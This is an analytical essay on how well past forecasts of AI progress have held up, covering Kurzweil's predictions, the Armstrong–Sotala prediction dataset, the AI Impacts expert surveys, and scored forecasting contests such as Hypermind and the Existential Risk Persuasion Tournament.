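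The different ways of dividing up the text can't explain the gap. Even if Kurzweil was right about all 127 predictions he counted as correct, and every other statement on Armstrong's list was false, he would have scored 74%. The graders must have used different standards. Many of the predictions concern what most people will do. For example, Kurzweil expected that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Dictation software was on sale by then, but most people still typed. A grader who asks whether the technology existed will give higher marks than one who asks whether most people used it, and an author can easily replace the second question with the first. Simon did something similar with the music.

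A forecaster marked 86% correct has little reason to change anything, but one marked 42% correct needs to look for a common cause of the misses. Kurzweil has kept his best-known date, 2029, for a computer that can pass the Turing test by conversing like a person.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used 257 predictions made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered for the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if the forecaster gave a date by which human-level AI was 50% likely, he used that. He took the median when a prediction combined several experts' opinions.

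In the paper's data, 21 of the 62 predictions labelled expert and 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert placed AI 16 to 25 years away. This was the most common range, with 36% of these predictions. The data did not support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

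The paper's conclusion that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that seems to have recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good therefore appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Katja Grace of AI Impacts could find the error only because the data were public.

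Armstrong then counted the predictions again, this time by the forecasters' actual occupations and with a wider window of 10 to 25 years. That window contained 54% of predictions by researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of the rest. He still saw a preference for the window in every group but the last, though the samples were tiny and the preference was weak among other AI researchers.

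*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how AI Impacts also cleaned the data, removing duplicates, survey results and statements that weren't about human-level AI, and adding some predictions that the original had missed. This left 65 entries. Predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away, but most were made within twenty years of each other, so this is a weak test of whether forecasters always put it the same distance away. The six predictions from before 1980 all put it less than 30 years away, sooner than the collection's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

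The results also depend on how a reader converts a prediction into a year. Armstrong's midpoint rule could give "in about 100 years" a date 50 years later than "within about 100 years", though the speakers may have meant much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not, and the median prediction moved from 2030 to 2037.

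Armstrong and Sotala found it damning that current predictions resembled the 15 that had already failed, most of which predated the 1990s. But human-level AI didn't exist by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed had failed. Predictions made 75 years ahead couldn't have failed by then, even if they were poorly reasoned. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence of which remaining forecasts were bad.

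Forecasters could keep placing AI exactly the same number of years away without being biased. Suppose AI depends on a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of being made each year, however long people have already waited. The median date is then always about 20 years away, and a well-informed forecaster should say "twenty years" in 1960, in 1980 and in 2000. People like Moravec, who expected steady growth in computing power to bring AI closer each year, can't use this defence. If the trend continued as expected and his date still moved back, something else in his model had to change.

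### Were the famous failures typical?

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and looked up many of the original predictions to see whether the field as a whole was as optimistic as Simon and Minsky. He concluded that enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some but not all of the pioneers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades.

The best evidence of what the wider field expected is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Only 27% expected a system with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50, which meant after 2022. In later data, AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered public predictions tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys.

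Some prominent scientists were openly doubtful. At a panel in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a room-sized computer of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a director of research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture of the field was almost completely false, and Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years but thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

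Muehlhauser suspects he would have shared their optimism after a few hours with Simon and Minsky, but would have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours of study. He admits he can't be sure, and he has the advantage of knowing who was right. His reading is still evidence that the case for doubt was available at the time.

After 1973 most AI researchers stopped naming dates for human-level AI. For the years 1971 to 1992, the archive contains only three individual predictions, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz, all based on extrapolations of computing power. The boom of the early 1980s mainly concerned expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. At a panel in 1984, older researchers warned their colleagues that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter". Researchers had become more careful about their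 promises, but without dated predictions they couldn't check whether their judgement of timing had improved.

The archive is also unrepresentative of the people who did make predictions. Muehlhauser classified 46 of the 65 entries in the cleaned version as coming from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists had co-founded the collectors' organisation, and Muehlhauser thinks people with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

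A collection of predicted dates for human-level AI also makes optimists look worse than sceptics, because only the early dates have had time to fail. A narrower milestone like chess can reveal predictions that were too sceptical as well as those that were too optimistic. Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion passed without one, while Levy dismissed the idea as science fiction and a computer later became champion.

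Old quotations are also poor material for measuring calibration. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that past long-range forecasts were often too vague to judge, rarely gave a confidence level, and usually offered no simple method for comparison. "Within a generation, I am convinced" might mean 60% or 99%, and one failure counts much more heavily against a forecaster who meant 99%.

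One quotation per person cannot show who learned from a mistake. Historians can follow Simon, Minsky and Moravec because they were famous enough that interviewers and publishers kept asking for their views. Most people in the archive appear only once. When AI Impacts cleaned the data, it deleted repeated predictions that the same person had made within ten years of each other. That was reasonable for counting opinions, but the deleted entries could have shown people changing their minds.

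## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Each round asks AI researchers nearly the same questions, whether or not they have made public predictions, and requests probabilities as well as dates.

| Round | Authors invited | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Everyone who had published at either of two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML | 352 |
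| June–August 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 |
| October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 |
| December 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 21% of the 1,634 researchers contacted for the first round took part. The rate for 2023 was 15%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The organisers kept the invitations vague to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views about AI, and in 2023 they offered $50 for taking part. Neither measure could correct for bias in the field itself, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people who go into AI research may be more optimistic about it than others.

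### From three answers to one curve

The best-known question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve showing how the chance of HLMI rises over time.

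The organisers fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then average the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. The average can be far from the typical answer. If five people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 0%, 0%, 5%, 40% and 80%, the average is 25%, although the middle answer is 5%.

The organisers treat narrower tasks the same way. The surveys covered 32 of these in 2016, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and 39 in 2023. Respondents estimate when each task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to.

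### Were the 2016 forecasts right?

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared the 32 forecasts from 2016 with what had happened since. He judged them "just right" overall, counting six tasks that the researchers had dated too early and six too late. Only one task, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, was still undone at the date by which they had been 90% sure AI would do it. They had correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

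The forecasts balanced out because some were too early and others too late. In Alexander's table, nine tasks had a 50% date before 2023. AI achieved only one of them, winning at poker, on time, and three up to a year late. It had not achieved the other five, which included folding laundry and beating the best StarCraft players. But it had achieved six other tasks four or five years early, and five of those involved language or code.

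The dates also bunch together. Fifteen of the 32 fall in exactly 2026, ten years after the survey. In the 2022 survey, sixteen of the 32 fell in 2027, five years away. These round intervals suggest that many respondents had a general sense of "not soon, but not far off" and applied it to about half the tasks. They could be right on average and still know little about which tasks would come first.

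Some of the accuracy depends on how Alexander graded the forecasts. He used the respondents' median answers, which gave 2023 for the essay. Grace and her co-authors published a date of 2026, taken from the averaged curves, and by that date the essay came three years early. Alexander also marks two tasks, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, as achieved when he grades the 2016 forecasts but as still to come when he grades the 2022 ones. Without those two tasks, the number of early arrivals falls from six to four.

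A further problem is that the forecasts were about when each task would be feasible, but Alexander recorded when an AI system first did it. A laboratory might have been able to do a task earlier but not tried. Few laboratories had much to gain from mastering Angry Birds, for example. Herbert Simon excused his chess forecast by saying that the effort he expected never came, but a forecast of feasibility can be right even if nobody makes the effort. Some of the late tasks may therefore have been feasible on time, and some of the early ones feasible even earlier, which would make the 2016 group's forecasts look too slow.

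### The 2022 forecasts

Alexander judged the second round much more harshly. By the time he wrote, AI had done nine of the same 32 tasks, all before the dates the 2022 respondents had given. For eight of them, the respondents had given less than a 10% chance of success that early, which makes those eight clear misses.

Three of the nine had happened before anyone answered the survey. The program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. The organisers had kept such tasks on the list to keep the survey rounds consistent. Alexander wondered whether these tasks had confused respondents, who might assume that an old achievement on a list of future ones meant something harder. As a check, he looked at five tasks that his judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those to take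 between four and ten years.

This check is weaker than it looks, because if a company was three months from releasing a system that could do these tasks, they were already feasible by the survey's definition, and the correct answer was zero years for them too. But it does show that the respondents were badly wrong about what the leading laboratories could do at the time, and had not just forgotten past results. Across the whole list, the order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

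Alexander suspects that respondents choose a delay that sounds reasonable and give much the same one whenever someone asks. This resembles the habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. If respondents in 2022 had repeated the 2016 delays exactly, every predicted date would have moved six years later. The date for the median task moved three years, halfway between that and no change. On this account, the 2016 group had no special insight; its delays happened to fit the years that followed, and similar delays became badly wrong when progress sped up.

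### The 2016 list in 2026

The 50% dates for 28 of the 32 tasks have now passed. If the 2016 forecasts were well calibrated, AI should have achieved about 14 of the 28 by their dates. Alexander graded eight as successes and eight as failures. The other twelve came due from 2023 onwards, and six successes among them would bring the total to 14. It would be easy to argue that AI succeeded at translating as well as a fluent amateur and reading a passage aloud like a person, but running a 5-kilometre race and assembling any Lego set also require a capable robot.

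The largest errors are among the four tasks with later dates. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2037. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. That makes the 2016 date about 40 years too late. Errors in the other direction cannot yet be that large, because a task expected in 2020 can be only six years overdue by 2026.

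In 2023 the organisers added a harder question about mathematics, in which an AI system is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans". Each of the seven Millennium Prize problems carries a million-dollar reward. Respondents that year put the task 27 years away, in about 2050. Todd gives a median of about 2054 for the December 2024 round. AI Impacts announced that round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose title ends "sooner than we thought", but the researchers' date for this question seems to have moved slightly later. The four-year change is small for a forecast that far ahead, and the two figures may have been calculated differently.

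AI reached the milestone in less than two years. Todd reports that it solved one Millennium Prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A strict judge might therefore say that the Riemann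 proof fails the condition about human input, which could delay the resolution, but hardly until 2054.

A median of 2054 still leaves some probability for 2026. If respondents thought success was equally likely each year until it happened, a 50% chance within 30 years would imply a 4% to 5% chance in the first two. The actual figure depends on how many respondents gave very early dates. Unless a large minority did, this was a miss, and a worse one than the Angry Birds forecast. The results were also slow to reach readers. At the end of October 2025, ten months after the researchers had answered, Grace still described them as "coming soon".

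### The thirteen-year shift

The dates for full human-level AI moved differently from those for the tasks. The table lists the dates for HLMI and for a similar question about when machines could take over every occupation.

| | 2016 round | 2022 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
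| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median year for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shortened as the years passed, as it should if nothing surprising happens. Over the next fourteen months, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that period are the obvious explanation, although the organisers didn't ask respondents why they had chosen their dates.

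The jump doesn't seem to come from the wider invitation list, because the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences held much the same views as everyone else. It also remains when the 2023 figure includes only the people given fixed years, who tend to answer later. They put the 50% date for HLMI 34 years away, which was still sooner than the 37 years that the two question groups together gave in 2022.

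Forecasts for the narrower tasks moved much less. The average date for the 32 repeated tasks came forward by one year, and the dates for eleven of them moved later. A one-year change matters more when a task is only five or ten years off. But the 2022 respondents had just missed on those tasks, repeatedly and in the same direction, while the HLMI forecast of 2060 had not yet been tested. If researchers had been correcting a known error, they should have changed their forecasts for the narrower tasks the most. They seem instead to have formed a new impression of the distant future and kept roughly their old sense of how long a hard task takes.

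### Two questions, sixty-nine years apart

In 2023 the researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. The organisers put the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But they chose those people at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

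Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, which has exceeded 60 years in every round they compared, but they suggest several possibilities. Before the occupations question, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that they think will be among the last to be automated, which may bring obstacles to mind. Some people may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may estimate when employers will adopt the machines, although they are told not to. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

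Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot. He compares them with Americans in a 2010 poll, who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". Grace's own figures fit this. According to AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*, only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Most respondents study some narrower technical problem.

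Answers also depend on whether the question fixes the year or the probability, though the two forms are logically equivalent. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Tom Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers from 2023. When the organisers asked how long it would be until HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, the median answer was 20 years. When they asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so the organisers weight them equally.

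Adamczewski also tested how much the later calculations affect the result. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted curve turned into 99.98%. But he found that replacing the gamma curves with ones that fit every point barely changed the overall dates.

Taking the median of the curves instead of the average made a larger difference. A few people who think HLMI is imminent raise the average for the early years, and a few who think it will never happen lower it for the later ones. How extreme these people are doesn't affect the median, so it starts lower and then rises faster. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is better. He also merges the tasks and occupations questions, and arrives at a 50% date of 2073. The same set of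 answers can therefore give 2047, 2073 or 2116.

This spread is several times larger than the 13-year shift, but it doesn't invalidate it. The organisers used the same wordings and the same calculation in 2022 and 2023, so a constant bias wouldn't affect the comparison. The spread does make it hard to say what the researchers forecast, and so whether they will have missed. If machines can do everything by 2060, the survey will have been nearly right judged by its HLMI figure, but half a century out judged by its occupations figure. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has had far more publicity. He would prefer people to report a range, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, along with the extent of the disagreement. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

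### Did anyone change their mind?

Only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016. Each round therefore measures the field's opinion at one moment, and the difference between two rounds reflects both researchers changing their minds and changes in who belongs to the field. Suppose half of all researchers expect HLMI in 20 years and the other half in 60, for an average of 40. If newcomers raise the first group's share to three-quarters, the average drops to 30 years even though nobody has changed their mind. The median can also stay steady while many people change their minds in opposite directions, as may have happened between 2016 and 2022.

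Turnover among respondents probably didn't cause most of the jump in 2023. Fourteen months is a short time to replace a field, and the best-documented difference between groups of respondents is too small. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so their share would have had to rise from almost none to almost all. Many researchers must have brought their dates forward, but the survey can't show which ones, and that is what matters for judging whether they learned from their misses. Tetlock had each expert's earlier answers, so he could measure how far their revisions fell short of what they should have been. The surveys of AI researchers used two separate samples, so nobody can tell whether the people who missed the arrival of ChatGPT revised more or less than those who saw it coming.

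The survey also records numbers without the reasoning behind them, so readers can't tell a researcher who rebuilt a model of AI progress from one who picked a smaller round number. Some respondents may have just adjusted the last published date, because the invitations link to earlier results. Separating these cases requires asking the same people the same questions again and asking for their reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) set out to do this.

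### What the organisers changed

Grace's team has deliberately kept its method mostly unchanged. AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical, made small edits to outdated task descriptions, and retained every framing once it was clear that framing affected the answers. In a 2019 follow-up, other researchers reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), this limits how far their data can be compared with the other surveys.

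AI Impacts changed its survey by tripling the number of venues it drew respondents from, paying respondents, and adding tasks closer to current systems, such as fine-tuning a language model or building a website that takes payments. The 2023 report also acknowledges signs that these experts "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask", and cites the framing effects as evidence. AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds, which would change how it turns answers into dates.

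The surveys give respondents no feedback. A researcher who said in 2022 that AI was ten years from giving good answers to open-ended questions received no score when ChatGPT was released three months later. The organisers could send each respondent a score with their original answers and invite them to take the survey again. People who had seen their scores would no longer be typical of the field, so including them in the main sample would make the results somewhat less comparable with earlier rounds. The organisers could avoid this by keeping the returning group separate.

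## Scored tournaments and forecasting platforms

Unlike the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, competitors in a forecasting tournament receive scores, and many win money for accuracy. They also give full probability ranges and forecast under written resolution rules, so outsiders can check which forecasts missed and whether the same community did better next time.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to a proper scoring rule. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from school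 to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and adversarial robustness, meaning how often a system still recognises an image that someone has slightly altered to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, while the other two were nearer the middle of their ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more falling outside would have been about 5%. The forecasters underestimated the systems' abilities and slightly overestimated their robustness, which worried Steinhardt because robustness is more relevant to safety.

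Jacob Steinhardt didn't think he would have done better than the contestants. Their 2021 forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 had astonished him, since the best score at the time was 6.9%, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. *Language models surprised us* (Cotra, 2023) quotes a similar view from MATH's creators, who had found that scores rose very slowly as models grew and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. They may have been right, since Google's Minerva used several new techniques to reach 50.3%, but those techniques arrived within eighteen months.

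Google published the Minerva paper a day before the deadline. If it had waited until July, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. A contestant could therefore blame the miss on bad luck, although a short delay would only have postponed it by a year, because the contestants had forecast just 21% for June 2023.

Steinhardt considered three other explanations. The prizes were small, averaging about $20 per person for each yearly question. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. The contestants may have been unskilled, or too used to forecasting geopolitics. He could check these because he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using software that accepted any range. Even with these advantages,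 Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% by 2026, a level Minerva reached four years early.

The software is a more plausible excuse for the MMLU miss than for the MATH miss. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, gave a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile, and he called that prediction quite poor.

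Another reader suggested a better method, which was to look at how scores on earlier benchmarks had changed just after their release. On one language test, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Few people had yet tried to build a system for MATH, so a low score was weak evidence of how hard it would be to raise. The reader would still have given a low probability to human-expert scores, but more than 5% to a score of 80%.

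People also disagreed about what the misses implied for AI more broadly. One view was that if benchmark forecasts had underestimated the pace of progress, forecasts of human-level AI probably had too. One reply, in a discussion connected with Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective*, was that a few data points shouldn't count for so much, because an earlier analysis of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus had found weak signs of the opposite error. Steinhardt's talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) also discussed what people should and shouldn't conclude from MATH.

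### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the hour he spent on them with his research group. For MATH, they listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as a better method of choosing among its many attempted answers, and estimated how much each might add. This suggested a score of 71%. They also looked at the trend. The score had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that pace it would reach 85% by June 2023. But on other benchmarks gains had usually slowed after a first large jump, so they reduced the pace to 60% of what it had been, which also gave 71%. They allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress.

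Steinhardt then noted that he had underestimated progress before and might need to adjust upwards. He settled on 71%, then moved to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%. This was a method revision because he now had a written procedure that accounted for his past error, whereas in 2021 he had offered only an impression that the contestants were too optimistic.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
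|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's forecasts were slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, but both results fell well inside his ranges. The Metaculus forecasts were close to his and, by his own assessment, slightly better. Two results can't establish good calibration, but they are consistent with a corrected bias.

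The Hypermind contestants did well on MATH and badly on MMLU, where the result was again far outside their range. On MATH, Minerva's result meant they started from 50% instead of 7%. On MMLU, they expected a gain of only five points in a year, although the best score had risen by 7.5 points between December 2021 and March 2022. Steinhardt had publicly called their MMLU forecast too low a month before the contest closed. Chinchilla, the best system on MMLU, scored 54.9% on the test's science and mathematics questions, while Minerva scored 75%. Those questions make up a third of the test, so combining the two systems would add 6.7 points and bring the score to 74.2%, which was already above the Hypermind median, without any new ideas. Some contestants may never have updated their old forecasts, but the error remained in the platform's combined forecast.

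After the deadline, Steinhardt also checked his reasoning. The winning MATH system was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write out its solutions step by step. He had foreseen most of the sources of improvement, but he forgot that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. He had also assumed that every new system would keep Minerva's advantages, but the winner used much less mathematical training data than Minerva.

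The result also depended on the rules. The same OpenAI paper described a method that scored about ten points higher, but it didn't count because it had used forbidden training data. Weeks after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%, but the question was meant for systems without calculators. Steinhardt called it "perhaps a bit sketchy" to be both a forecaster and the judge of ambiguous cases. His dual role mattered little here, because even 84.3% would have been at only about the 80th percentile of his forecast.

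Longer-range forecasts for MATH also improved. In 2021, Hypermind contestants expected a score of 52% by June 2025. In July 2022, the Metaculus median for the same date was 88%. The best score by 1 January 2025 was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). The error therefore shrank from more than 40 percentage points to about seven, mostly because the later forecasters had seen Minerva. Their forecast was still too low, implying an error rate of 12%, more than twice the best system's 5.2%.

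The final community forecast on Barnett's question was 95%, which was nearly perfect, but people could change their answers until the day the question closed, and by then the results had been published. A platform's forecasts are hard to judge without knowing when people made them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, split almost equally between superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters have been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or catastrophic risk in general. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with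 rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate, but that few changed their minds.

The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about the rest of the century. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of them. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

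| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' Olympiad forecast was close to Paul Christiano's 8%, and the superforecasters' was much lower. AI's gold medal in July 2025 was a surprise of 3.5 bits for the experts and 5.4 bits for the superforecasters. Someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI should afterwards have favoured the experts by nearly 4 to 1. The combined ratio for all four results should be far lower than the roughly 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the individual ratios, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all four.

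The 2025 Olympiad was the last one before the deadline, so a superforecaster could say that gold came only just in time. A delay of one year would have saved the forecast, but the view of AI behind it would still have been wrong, because progress was quick and fairly steady. An AI system had already reached silver-medal standard in 2024, and one trader on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* responded to that news with "It's over". The systems that won gold in 2025 all failed the hardest problem, but *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several had perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad.

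The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but they may not be typical of AI researchers. Some of the tournament's AI questions had answers from fewer than ten specialists. Many experts belonged to the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously. 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

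### How equal scores can hide different misses

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily have arisen by chance. This is compatible with the experts' lead on AI because they did worse elsewhere. On climate technology, both groups expected too much, and the experts expected more:

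| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The AI experts and the climate experts each expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. AI progressed even faster than the AI experts expected, so they looked more accurate than the superforecasters, while the climate experts looked less accurate because climate technology barely progressed. Averaging the results across both fields hides the fact that the superforecasters' general doubt about rapid change helped their accuracy on climate technology and hurt it on AI.

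Two very different forecasters can also get nearly the same average score. Suppose one gives a 2.3% chance to each of twenty unlikely events, another gives 8.6% to each, and one event happens. The second forecaster scores much better on the event that happened but slightly worse on each of the nineteen that didn't. Their average Brier scores are 0.048 and 0.049, and their average surprise is 0.30 bits for both. These averages would mislead a reader who cares only about the event that happened.

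Neither group's typical member beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the existing trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A no-change formula does well on such questions, though it would have done very badly on MATH. Educated members of the public did far worse than the participants, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which suggests the participants weren't merely guessing. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one more standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that this median beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

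The forecasters would probably have done better on AI if they had expected the steep growth in training costs to continue. Cotra reports that both groups expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million, while she expected one to exceed $1 billion by 2025. Participants argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million, that recent growth couldn't last, and that more efficient methods would offset the growth of the models. The experts started with higher estimates and lowered them during the discussion.

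*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the growth rates implied by such answers with estimates from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch estimated yearly growth in spending at 34% to 91%, compared with 6% to 11% for the superforecasters and 6% to 20% for the experts. Over seven years, growth of 11% a year roughly doubles spending, while growth of 34% multiplies it almost eightfold. A forecaster who underestimates spending will probably also underestimate many of the abilities it buys, so several misses may share this cause.

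Accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-run danger, which differed widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. If the worried participants had been right about AI's speed, one might expect them to have scored better on the short-term questions.

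A result can only favour one view over another if the two views gave it different probabilities. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near one. People who disagreed sharply about 2100 had given similar answers for 2024, so events in 2024 gave little evidence about which group was right. Questions about AI were also a minority of those scored. Karger and his colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence supporting their beliefs when feedback is far off. A simpler explanation is that the two groups disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do, which a mathematics benchmark doesn't test.

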